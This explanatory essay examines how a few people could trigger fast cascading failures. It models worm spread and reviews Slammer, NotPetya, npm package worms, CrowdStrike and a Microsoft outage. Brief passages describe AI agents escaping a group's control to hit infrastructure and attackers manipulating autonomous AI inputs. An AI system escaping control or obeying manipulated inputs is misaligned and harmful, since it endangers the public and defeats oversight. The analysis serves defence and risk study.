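# How a few people could set off a fast AI-driven chain of failures, and how fast such chains have run

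## What a cascade is and what sets its speed

A cascade is a chain of failures in which each failure helps cause the next. For example, an overloaded power line shuts off and its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which then shut off too. A fund's forced sales lower prices, which forces another fund to sell. A worm, a program that copies itself between machines without human help, turns each machine it infects into a new source of infection. Some people who work on AI risk worry that a small group could use AI and shared computer systems to start a cascade that spreads faster than people can respond.

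The claim has three separable parts: that a few people are enough to start the failures, that the harm then spreads by itself, and that it spreads too fast for anyone to stop. People have argued for different parts, with varying degrees of confidence.

### Who has made the claim

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general argument that a few people might be able to devastate civilisation. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop a small group from acting, no dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.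 A technology creates a "Type-1" vulnerability when it is so destructive and so easy to use that those few people make devastation extremely likely. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade, or something at least as bad.

He also argues that the more destructive a single incident is, the harder it can be to cause and still leave the world vulnerable. Suppose a team of five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device with a year's work. He thinks it possible that the great majority of cities would escape destruction. Now suppose the same team could, with the same effort, make a biological agent that kills billions in a single release. Civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team has to succeed. Spreading is one way for a single incident to become very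 destructive. In a digital cascade, on a smaller scale, one successful trigger (the first act or fault, and the people behind it if there are any) causes damage that would otherwise take many attackers.

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is making the world so easy to destroy and stressed the downsides of relying too much on governance as the remedy.

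*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several risks that could contribute to an AI-driven cascade. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. In one competition, an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Agents also act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm. The executive summary lists these risks separately and does not connect them into one chain of events. It also leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. The report's evidence dates from before December 2025.

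The claim about timing comes from an April 2026 interview. Mike Allen, a co-founder of the news outlet Axios, told Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that AI companies kept telling him a "world-shaking" cyberattack could well come that year. "I think that's totally possible," Altman answered in Axios' *OpenAI's warning*, adding that avoiding one would take a tremendous amount of work. He gave no probability, mechanism or size, so his answer can't be scored later as a forecast. Axios (2026), in its own column on the interview, attributed the fear more widely to technology, business and government officials, and noted that Altman has every reason to hype the technology to raise money. In September Altman told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", which is even vaguer.

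### Cascades, common causes and separate attacks

Ten thousand machines can go down on the same day without a cascade. They may all depend on one thing that broke. For example, if a supplier ships a faulty update, every customer who installs it loses service, without any customer passing the fault to another. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Or a hundred criminal crews, each with its own copy of the same AI model, may have chosen the same day to break into a hundred sets of targets.

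One way to tell these apart is to imagine that someone had unplugged a single early victim. In a cascade, everything downstream of that machine might have stayed up. With a faulty update, unplugging one customer would have saved only that customer, and with a hundred crews, stopping one would have left the other ninety-nine at work.

Speed also means something different in each case. A common-cause failure has no doubling time (the time in which the number of affected machines, accounts or institutions doubles). It grows as fast as customers install the update, and a quick response can only withdraw the update from those who do not have it yet and shorten the outage for the rest. Separate attacks grow roughly in line with the number of attackers. Only a cascade spreads from its victims to new ones. Real events can mix these. If attackers plant a worm in software that thousands of companies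 trust, the first victims share a common cause, and the worm then spreads from them to others.

People who warn of a big AI-enabled attack often have different kinds of event in mind. In February Axios (2026) asked seven former officials and security experts what such an attack would look like. Some thought that a series of smaller attacks could be just as dangerous as one large one. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, expected a strike on a few targets or one industry, because it makes no sense for an attacker to use up its best offensive tools on everything at once. That is a good argument about calculating attackers, but it is much weaker for attackers who want maximum chaos or who lose control of what they started. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, worried about loss of control. He described a non-state group whose AI agents escape its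 control and hit critical infrastructure, probably in a poorly protected sector such as water or food.

### What AI contributes

AI can be the attacker's tool. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, told Axios that he feared AI would help adversaries get into power systems faster and disable the backups too. In this role, AI lets more people start an attack and shortens each step, but people still choose the aim.

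Harm can also spread through AI systems. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, expected attackers to manipulate the data and context that autonomous systems take in, so that the AI does harm while working as designed. The vulnerable population (all the machines or institutions that a given cascade can affect) then includes AI systems. Nakasone's runaway agents start as a tool and then become the thing that spreads.

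The remaining role is different because AI capability itself grows, which a count of affected machines would miss. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will accelerate dramatically before 2030, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. This growth need not hurt anyone directly. The danger is that a small group might gain abilities that nobody else has had time to prepare for. The model below fits this process only loosely, partly because there is no obvious population for it to use up.

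### The growth model

The standard description of a spreading worm comes from epidemiology:

di/dt = K i (1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines that are affected, from 0 to 1, t is time, and di/dt is the rate at which that share grows. K is the number of new victims each affected machine finds per unit of time at the start, when almost all vulnerable machines are still unaffected. The factor (1 − i) is the share not yet affected.

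While i is small, (1 − i) is close to 1 and the share grows exponentially, multiplying by e^(Kt) over a time t. It doubles when e^(Kt) = 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / K, or about 0.69 / K. As the worm spreads, more of its attempts reach machines that already have it. Growth, in machines per hour, peaks when half the vulnerable machines are infected and then slows, which gives the curve an S shape. Once 90% are infected, nine out of ten attempts that reach a vulnerable machine find one that already has the worm.

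Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted this equation to Code Red, a worm that attacked web servers in July 2001. Using the hourly rate of attack traffic recorded at one site, they got a K of about 1.8 an hour, which implies a doubling time of about 23 minutes. When the same code became active again on 1 August, K had dropped to about 0.7, a doubling time of roughly an hour. They inferred that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in the meantime, so random attempts found a vulnerable one less often. Repairs made in advance therefore leave fewer machines to infect and slow the worm's spread among the rest.

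The equation fits well for one so simple, but it relies on two strong assumptions, that K is constant and that contacts are random. An earlier version of Code Red had a bug that sent every copy after the same sequence of targets, so it grew only linearly and did not spread far. Chance also affects how far a worm spreads in a given time. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated a similar worm 100 times. After four hours it had reached 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but a defence designed to cope with 95 outbreaks in 100 had to allow for 80%. Contacts between banks or between power lines are even further from random, so the equation is only a rough guide for them.

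Now add removal. If defenders clean or disconnect affected machines at a rate m, the equation becomes

di/dt = K i (1 − i) − m i

At the start, this is close to di/dt = (K − m) i. If K is below m, the affected share shrinks and the spread dies out. If K is above m, the share grows, though more slowly than it would without removal, with a doubling time of ln 2 / (K − m). To stop the spread, defenders therefore have to remove the average infected machine before it has infected one other. In this model a cleaned machine can be reinfected, and when K is above m the share settles at 1 − m/K. If cleaning also makes machines immune, the outbreak eventually runs out of machines to infect, but the condition for early growth is the same.

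The simulations by Moore and colleagues show this threshold. Their parameters imply that each infected machine infected another about every 20 minutes, somewhat faster than in the fit to the real Code Red. A system that blocked infected machines one by one contained the worm completely if it reacted to each within 20 minutes. With any longer delay, the worm would eventually reach every vulnerable machine. Manual repair is much slower than that. If somewhat more than half of the servers were safe after 11 days, m was around 0.0035 an hour, about 500 times smaller than Code Red's K.

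### Response time against doubling time

Response time is the time from the first harm to the first action that slows the spread, including the time needed to notice that anything is wrong. Suppose one machine is affected at the start and the number doubles every hour. After 4.5 hours, 2^4.5 or about 23 machines are affected, few enough that a small team could deal with them by hand. After 13 hours, the number is 2^13, or about 8,000. Defenders who respond at 13 hours instead of 4.5 take just under three times as long and face about 360 times as many affected machines.

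As long as most of the vulnerable population is untouched, a worm that starts on one machine will have infected 2 raised to the power (response time / doubling time) machines when defenders respond, so only the ratio of the two times matters. A 13-hour response works very well against a worm that doubles once a day, since only one or two machines are infected by then. A 4.5-hour response is far too slow for a worm that doubles every ten minutes, because 27 doublings bring the total to 134 million machines, if that many vulnerable machines exist. Slammer, a worm of 2003, doubled in a matter of seconds, too fast for any human response. Halving the response time helps defenders as much as halving the worm's speed. In the invented case, cutting the response time from 13 hours to 6.5 reduces the number of infected machines from 8,000 to about 90.

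Moore and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated filters that recognise a worm and block every copy at once. A response within two hours was enough against a worm like Code Red. A worm ten times as fast required a response within 18 minutes, and one a hundred times as fast, within 2 minutes. These deadlines are not far apart when counted in doublings, at about 9 for the slowest worm (where they applied a stricter standard of success) and 13 or 14 for the others.

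A fast response is not enough, though. Those results assume that the filter covers the whole internet. When the filter was placed only in the 100 best-connected networks, it covered 99.7% of the paths between networks. The worm ten times as fast as Code Red still spread through the remaining paths and reached at least 18% of vulnerable machines, however quickly the filter reacted.

### Four questions for every case

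Worms, market crashes and blackouts have little in common technically, but four questions make them comparable.

A state, a criminal or a careless engineer may have triggered a cascade, or it may have started without anyone triggering it. Which of these happened bears directly on the claim that a few people are enough to set one off.

The useful measure of a true cascade's speed is its doubling time, compared with the response time. For a common-cause failure, it is the time the failure takes to reach its full extent.

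A raw count of affected machines can be a misleading measure of how far a cascade spread, because 10,000 machines may be a small fraction of the vulnerable population or all of it.

A cascade can stop because people intervene, an automatic limit cuts in, or it runs out of targets. Code Red infected almost 360,000 machines in about fourteen hours. According to Staniford and colleagues, it had already found most of the servers it could find when a timer in its code switched it off at midnight.

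## Computer worms from Slammer in 2003 to the package worms of 2025 and 2026

The Code Red worm took most of a day to spread through the internet's vulnerable web servers. Eighteen months later, on Saturday 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm spread through a different set of vulnerable machines in about ten minutes. It remains the clearest measured case of a cascade that people had no chance of stopping. The best-known worms since then did far more damage, and the most recent ones spread through the public code libraries that programmers build on.

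### How fast Slammer spread

Slammer attacked computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software or its desktop version. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs the outbreak from traffic that reached several monitored networks. The first infections came slightly before 05:30 UTC. After about three minutes, the infected machines were together sending more than 55 million probes a second, each an attempt to infect a machine at a randomly chosen internet address. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines.

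The team counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true total was certainly higher, because a mistake in the worm's random number generator kept many copies from ever probing the monitored networks.

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, a preliminary analysis by the same team of Moore, Paxson and colleagues, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second. It put Code Red's doubling time at about 37 minutes, while the fit by Staniford and colleagues gave about 23, so the Code Red figure depends a good deal on whose data one uses.

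These doubling times give a rough idea of how long each worm needed. Starting from one machine, it takes log₂ N doublings to reach N machines:

- Slammer: log₂ 75,000 is about 16 doublings. At 8.5 seconds each, that is about 2.3 minutes.
- Code Red: log₂ 359,000 is about 18 doublings. At 37 minutes each, that is about 11 hours.

Both calculations assume that growth never slows, so the times they give are too short. For Code Red, the growth model accounts for the difference. In the model, the worm infects half of the vulnerable servers in about 11 hours and 90% in about 13, which fits the outbreak's actual length of 14 hours. Slammer reaches 90% in under three minutes in the same model, but it may have needed as many as ten in reality because it hit a limit that the model leaves out.

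### Why Slammer was faster than Code Red, and what slowed it

Both worms picked addresses at random. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply before it could send itself across. Many addresses never replied, so it had to wait for those attempts to time out. Each copy ran many attempts in parallel, but an operating system can only handle so many at once, so the copy spent most of its time waiting and network delay determined how fast the worm spread.

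The whole Slammer worm fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, compared with about 4,000 bytes for Code Red. Because Slammer was so small and needed no reply, an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. The fastest machine that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000 probes a second, and the average early in the outbreak was around 4,000.

That average allows a rough check on the doubling time. There are about 4.3 billion internet addresses of the kind Slammer probed. If 75,000 of them were vulnerable, about one probe in 57,000 would find a victim. At 4,000 probes a second, an infected machine would find one roughly every 14 seconds, which implies a doubling time of about 10 seconds. This is close to the measured 8.5 seconds, and would be closer if somewhat more than 75,000 machines were vulnerable. The preliminary analysis also estimates that each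 infected machine found about 7 new victims a minute, which implies a doubling time of about 6 seconds in the growth model. The published figures therefore do not quite agree, but any doubling time from 6 to 10 seconds is far too fast for people to respond to.

Slammer slowed down because it filled the network, an effect nobody had designed as a defence. New copies often shared a connection with machines that were already sending at full speed, so each infection added less traffic than the one before. Some networks shut down under the load.

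The speed also made less popular software a practical target for fast attacks. A worm that scans at random finds victims slowly when few machines run the software it attacks, so attackers had seen little promise in software that ran on fewer than about 20,000 machines. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm like Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour.

### Why filtering came too late

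Within an hour, many sites had set their equipment to block Slammer's traffic, which was quick by the standards of human institutions. Conditions for blocking it were close to ideal because the traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few essential services needed. If the worm had used the same channel as ordinary web traffic, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm.

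The filters relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had reached almost every susceptible machine long before the first filter was installed. An hour is more than 420 of Slammer's doubling times. To hold the worm to about 1,000 machines, defenders would have had to act worldwide within about 85 seconds of the first infection. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could work against such a worm.

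The effective response would have been to patch the machines beforehand. Microsoft had released a patch the previous year, before the weakness became public, but at least 75,000 machines still did not have it.

Slammer caused harm through its traffic and by disabling database servers, although it carried no instructions to damage anything. Part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, as did the data-entry terminals of the emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington. Airlines cancelled flights, and the worm also interfered with elections. In most cases, a site's own infected machines had flooded its internet connection or crashed its network equipment. One infected database server could cut off every other computer in the building, including those the worm could not infect, so a count of 75,000 infected machines understates the extent of the harm. However, most of the large networks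 that carry traffic between providers stayed up.

A less noticeable worm might have been worse. Moore and colleagues pointed out that if Slammer had stopped probing after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. The worm's author would then have had tens of thousands of servers to use later.

Nobody has publicly identified Slammer's author. The worm was 376 bytes long, so there is no reason to think it took more than one person to write. Slammer is therefore decent evidence that a few people can start a cascade too fast to stop. It is weaker evidence that they can cause a catastrophe, because most of the disruption ended within days.

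### A simulated worm that needs half a second

Slammer sent nearly all its probes to addresses with nothing to infect. Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004), in *The top speed of flash worms*, simulated a similar worm whose author already knew where every vulnerable machine was. In the simulation, it reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. They had previously estimated that such a worm would take less than 30 seconds, and now said they had "grossly over-estimated" the time.

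Nicol (2006), in *Top speed of flash worms revisited*, noted that the result depends on finding and using machines with very fast connections, including the one that launches the worm. But he calculated that, under the same assumptions, a better-organised worm could spread nearly twice as fast.

A worm like this would finish spreading before anyone saw an alert. The simulation is best read as an estimate of what networks physically allow, and it provides little evidence of how likely anyone is to release such a worm. The worm's author would need a complete, current list of a million machines and one attack that works on all of them. No publicly documented worm has come near this speed.

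### WannaCry and NotPetya

The two most damaging worms on record both spread in 2017. They used the same attack tool, which the US National Security Agency had developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April. Microsoft had released a patch in March, before the worms spread, as it had with Slammer.

WannaCry appeared on 12 May. It encrypted the files on each machine it infected and demanded a ransom. Over one weekend it hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run National Health Service hospitals and related services, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Estimates of the worldwide loss range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion or more. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

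Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, halted WannaCry's spread largely by accident about seven hours after it began. Before doing anything else, each copy of the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it shut itself down if it got an answer. Hutchins registered the address to study the worm, and from then on, new copies that could reach the address did nothing. This didn't help people whose files were already encrypted, and variants without the check soon appeared. One person could stop most of a worldwide outbreak in a single step, without touching any infected machines, because the worm contained this check, and defenders can't count on future worms having one.

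NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, tax software that many Ukrainian businesses used, and they sent the worm out as an update. NotPetya began as a common-cause failure and became a cascade as it spread by itself from machine to machine inside each company's network. It looked like ransomware, but paying did not bring the files back.

The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that NotPetya brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds and fully infected part of a major Ukrainian transport hub in 16 seconds. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. It could rebuild its network quickly only because one copy of the data that controls who may log in to what had survived, in an office in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the worm arrived.

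No one stopped NotPetya the way Hutchins stopped WannaCry. Within a network, it mostly ran until it had no more machines to reach or until staff pulled out the cables. It didn't spread much beyond companies with some connection to Ukraine, because it did not search the whole internet for victims. Even so, the White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the drug company Merck lost several hundred million.

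NotPetya shows that a small team backed by a state can launch a very damaging cascade, but not that the same team could have done it without a state. In 2018 the US and British governments attributed NotPetya to the Russian military, and in 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence agency over a series of attacks that included it. These officers had salaries, time, protection from arrest and access to a supplier that their side had already broken into, and part of their worm came from another country's intelligence agency. AI would reduce the need for a state's support to the extent that it can replace what the two agencies supplied.

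NotPetya is also relevant to the argument that calculating attackers will limit themselves to a few targets. The state behind it seems to have been aiming at Ukraine, but it lost control of how far the worm spread, and companies across Europe and the United States were hit, as were some in Russia.

### Worms that spread through software registries

Modern programs consist largely of code that their developers did not write. JavaScript programmers download ready-made packages of code from npm, a public registry owned by the software company GitHub. People called maintainers look after each package. Any package can rely on others, so one installation may bring in hundreds, and automated build systems install packages constantly.

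A package worm spreads through software that people install themselves, so it doesn't have to look for machines. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) describes the cycle in general terms. When someone installs an altered package, hidden code runs during the installation and searches the computer for stored login credentials. If any of these belong to a maintainer, the worm uses them to publish altered versions of that maintainer's packages, and the cycle repeats when other people install those.

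How fast a package worm spreads depends on how often people install new versions and how many of those people are maintainers. Anyone who installs an altered package may have their credentials stolen, but the worm can spread further only through those who can publish packages. The number of altered packages therefore measures how far the worm has spread, but is a poor guide to how many people it has harmed.

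#### Shai-Hulud, September 2025

The first of these worms to draw wide attention was Shai-Hulud. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), the company learned of the attack on 14 September 2025. It removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm, which stopped the worm from copying itself further. GitHub credits "timely action" by the company and maintainers with preventing an endless stream of attacks. That may be right, but the report does not include the time of the first infection or how long the removals took, so readers cannot compare the response time with the worm's speed.

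A smaller worm, CanisterWorm, followed in March 2026. It compromised nearly 50 npm packages, iTnews reported in *"CanisterWorm" supply chain malware attacks npm*. The worm carried dummy text instead of a working payload, and Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, thought the attacker was testing the whole chain before adding a real one.

#### TanStack, May 2026

The best public timeline comes from an attack on TanStack, a widely used family of packages for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 altered versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes. The times below come from TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026); the *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) by Grafana Labs, one of the victims; and the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026).

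| Time (UTC) | Minutes after first release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19:20 | 0 | The first batch of altered versions appears on npm |
| 19:21 | about 1 | The malicious code runs on build servers at Grafana Labs |
| 19:26 | 6 | The second batch appears |
| about 19:50 | about 30 | An outside researcher reports the attack publicly and npm's security team receives a warning |
| about 20:00 | about 40 | TanStack's maintainers begin to respond |
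| about 20:30 | about 70 | TanStack sends npm a full list and asks it to remove the files |
| about 21:00 | about 100 | TanStack begins to mark the altered versions as unsafe |
| 21:30 | about 130 | TanStack closes the route that the attacker used |
| 00:12 | about 290 | The official advisory appears, with removal still under way |

All 84 versions came from one compromised project, so the six minutes reflect a burst from a single source and have little to do with the worm's doubling time. The code could also spread from there by altering any packages that its victims maintained. TanStack did not know at the time how many people had downloaded the altered versions, and its postmortem gives no count of later infections from which to estimate K.

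Outsiders detected the attack in around half an hour. (TanStack wrote that it took 20 minutes, but its own timeline puts the first report at about 19:50.) TanStack acknowledged that it had no internal alerts. It was also lucky that the malicious code broke the project's automated tests, which made the attack easier to notice. TanStack thought a more careful attacker could have continued for hours longer. Nobody had spotted the preparations, which began some 26 hours before the first release.

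Removing the affected packages took longer than detecting them. npm does not let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages rely on, because that could break other people's software. For nearly all the affected packages, TanStack could only add a warning and wait for npm to delete the files. TanStack said the wait added hours during which people could still install them.

The attacker had prepared the malicious code under a made-up identity named "claude", which TanStack notes was not Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to TanStack's postmortem, the attack recombined techniques that others had already published. Its speed came from ordinary automation, with no sign that AI contributed to it.

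Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, became a victim in the first minute, but most of the harm came days later, and replacing all its credentials before then would have prevented it. The company replaced the credentials it thought the worm had stolen, but it missed one. Early on 14 May, an intruder used it to get in, and began copying the company's private code that afternoon. The security team learned of a ransom demand on the morning of 16 May and confirmed the break-in that evening, five days after the malicious code had first run. Grafana Labs refused to pay. It found that the intruder had copied its code without altering it and had not reached customers' production systems, and the security firm Mandiant later backed its findings.

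GitLab's *GMS-2026-418* (2026) records another wave of the campaign in the meantime, on 19 May. This one came through a compromised maintainer account and targeted packages for drawing charts.

#### ChainDrop, August 2026

A variant called ChainDrop provides the best evidence so far of a package worm spreading by itself. On 4 August 2026 an attacker took over the account of a single maintainer, whose packages for temporary data storage underlie a lot of other software. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), citing the security firm Socket, puts the first malicious release at 09:35 UTC. StepSecurity (2026), another security firm, reports that the worm had reached 433 more packages in an automated second wave by 13:20.

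IT Pro, in *'Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again'* (2026), reports that Aikido counted 444 altered packages in 1,381 versions. If 11 of those packages belonged to the first maintainer, the number grew about fortyfold in three hours and 45 minutes, doubling about every 42 minutes. That is close to Code Red's doubling time of 37 minutes. This is a rough average from two firms' counts, and growth of this kind comes in jumps because one stolen credential may open dozens of packages at once. But Microsoft found that the altered packages belonged to many unrelated publishers, so the worm was passing from victim to victim.

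People can, at least in principle, respond fast enough to a worm that doubles every 40 minutes. A response after half an hour, like the first report on TanStack, would have come before the first doubling. A response after five hours would have allowed seven doublings, enough to turn 11 packages into about 1,400 if the worm could find that many.

CSA Singapore, in *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)*, calculated that the compromised packages had a combined 2 billion downloads a month. This figure reflects how widely people use the packages, not how many machines the worm infected. It counts all downloads in a normal month, most of them unrelated to the altered versions, and includes automated systems downloading the same package repeatedly.

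ChainDrop also made it risky to respond quickly in the standard way. The usual first step after credentials are stolen is to cancel them, but SANS Internet Storm Center warned that doing this first would trigger a hidden part of the worm, which Microsoft describes as destructive. Victims had to find and remove that part before they could safely lock the attacker out. Microsoft also found that the worm could hide in the settings of AI coding tools and start again the next time a developer used them. ChainDrop followed fixed instructions, unlike the experimental worm of June 2026, which used a language model to reason about its targets.

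#### Slowing the spread in advance

Since people cannot respond within a minute, GitHub has tried to slow the worms down. GitHub (2026) lists several changes from the months before ChainDrop. Its tool for automatic updates now waits until a new version is three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. High-impact npm accounts can't publish for 72 hours after certain changes that often accompany a takeover. Maintainers can choose to have every new version held until someone approves it separately. Version 12 of the npm program no longer runs code during installation unless the user allows it.

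In the growth model, these measures lower K, the number of new victims that each victim produces. The three-day wait is probably the simplest to evaluate. Outsiders reported the altered TanStack versions within half an hour, so a project that waited three days before installing updates would almost certainly have avoided them. But the wait works only because other people install new versions sooner or inspect them. If everyone waited and nobody inspected the new versions, the attack would start three days later.

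These changes did not prevent ChainDrop, which still spread through code that runs during installation. In August, Microsoft recommended moving to version 12 of npm, among other steps. The protection was available but many people had not yet installed it, as with the patch that would have stopped Slammer.

#### Who is behind the package worms

IT Pro attributes the original worm to a group called TeamPCP, and Aikido suspected the same group of making CanisterWorm. Neither IT Pro nor iTnews links TeamPCP to a state. These worms are therefore better evidence than NotPetya that a few people are enough to set off a fast chain of failures, although they did far less harm than NotPetya, mainly stealing credentials and copying code.

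In May 2026, TeamPCP published the worm's source code, which researchers at Datadog Security Labs described as a complete and professional attack framework. The code was quickly taken down, but the researchers believe that people made several copies. Anyone with a copy can now start from a working worm, so the number of people able to trigger such a cascade has grown without help from AI.

It has also become harder to say who started a given outbreak, or to be sure that an old one is over. In 2025, GitHub responded to the Shai-Hulud worm by blocking uploads that contained known traces of it. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that in September 2026 a version researchers had already documented got past npm's scanning and appeared in four new package releases, after an absence of 111 days.

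## Faults in shared services, from CrowdStrike in 2024 to the outages of November 2026

GitHub's three-day wait protects against poisoned updates, but an accidental fault in an update can do just as much harm. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' computers. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, and by then about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, more than a hundred times as many as Slammer infected. In November 2026, Microsoft, the US air traffic network and the bank JPMorgan Chase all had serious outages within five days, and an attacker broke into a company whose code runs on many large websites. Some people concluded the events were connected.

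### How one file disabled 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon, which watches a computer for signs of an intruder. To keep up with new attacks, the company often sends Falcon small data files that describe what to look for. CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27.

CrowdStrike explained the fault in a root cause analysis that August. Files of this type could refer to 21 pieces of information about an event, but the code inside Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted anything in the 21st place, so the program never read it. The new file required a specific value there, so Falcon tried to read a 21st item that did not exist and crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checks missed the problem because they were also designed for 21 items.

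Falcon runs inside the core of the operating system, where it can monitor everything the computer does. A crash there stops the whole machine, while a crash in an ordinary program leaves the rest of the computer running.

This was a common-cause failure, so nothing had to spread from machine to machine. Computers fetched the file directly from CrowdStrike and crashed at an average rate of about 109,000 a minute. A worm that started on one machine would have had to double every 3.4 minutes to crash as many in the same time, which is much faster than Code Red spread. CrowdStrike already had a connection to every machine that crashed. The makers of NotPetya used a similar connection when they sent out their worm as a tax software update.

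Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Only machines running a recent version of Falcon were vulnerable, a much smaller group than all Windows machines, and most of them belonged to large organisations. Machines that were switched off for those 78 minutes were not affected. The period began just after midnight in New York and in the early afternoon in Sydney.

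Airlines and hospitals suffered because they run check-in desks, crew schedules and patient records on such machines. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, cancelled non-urgent procedures and visits for the day, and many family doctors in England could not open their patients' records. Tully and colleagues (2025) reported in *JAMA Network Open* that services were disrupted at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals whose online services they could monitor.

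The failure did spread in a limited way at Delta Air Lines. Cancelled flights left crews in the wrong cities, and the system that matches crews to flights could not keep up with the changes even after the computers worked again. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other US airlines recovered sooner.

### Why recovery took days

Crashed machines usually crashed again on restart, before they could download a correction. Somebody had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file, often in person. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, and some companies kept those keys on servers that had crashed too. Repairs took roughly ten days, although the file had done its damage in 78 minutes. CrowdStrike said that about 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July.

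Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It worked out that the outage had hit about a quarter of them, then modelled the cost of downtime in each industry rather than adding up reported losses. The figure omits smaller companies and everyone outside the United States. It includes about $860 million for six airlines, but Delta alone put its loss at about $500 million, so either Delta's loss was unusually large or the model's estimate for airlines was too low.

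### What a staged release would have changed

In a staged release, a supplier sends an update to a small group first, watches for trouble, and widens the group only if none appears. CrowdStrike already did this for new versions of Falcon itself, but it sent the data files to everyone at once because they are meant to catch new attacks quickly.

If CrowdStrike had first sent this file to 1% of the same machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million, because the crashes began almost immediately and the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Most affected customers would have lost only a few computers. The remedies CrowdStrike listed included releasing these files in stages and giving customers more control over when they receive them.

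Waiting can also give an attack time to spread, though. If the file had been meant to block a worm that doubled every ten minutes, a two-hour wait would have allowed 12 more doublings, enough to turn one infected machine into about 4,000. This is presumably why GitHub exempts security fixes from its own waiting period.

Staged release also catches only faults that show up early. The fault behind Microsoft's outage in November 2026 had passed through a gradual release that lasted weeks.

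### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026

About 430 million people use Microsoft 365, which includes email, documents and the meeting service Teams. According to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), the email service Exchange Online and everything that depends on it were down worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes. Full recovery took until the morning of 14 November. Microsoft attributed the outage to "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI".

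The problem was in the gateway servers, which carry traffic between users and Exchange Online. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) summarises a later explanation by Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive. In July, Microsoft began installing a software change that contained a defect. Under certain kinds of traffic, the defect could overwhelm a server until it stopped responding. The change reached servers around the world over several weeks, and nobody noticed a problem for more than three months. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because it was worst on newer hardware, while the tests relied mostly on older, less powerful machines and on different traffic.

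Three ordinary conditions then coincided. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams moved its traffic onto the gateway that Exchange Online uses. Nearly 14% of that gateway's servers were already out of service, which Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes to planned maintenance and Lamanna attributed to an unrelated issue from the day before. The report adds that North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft says the gateway would have handled the load without the defect.

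What followed was a true cascade. As servers stopped responding, an automatic system sent their traffic to the servers that still worked, and those became overloaded in turn. If a share f of the servers is out and total traffic stays the same, each remaining server carries

1 / (1 − f)

times its normal load. With 14% out, that is 1.16 times the normal load. With half out it is 2 times, and with 80% out it is 5 times. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. A worm slows down as it uses up its victims, but a failure of this kind puts more pressure on each survivor as it goes. Microsoft had barriers meant to keep a failure within one group of servers, and they did not hold.

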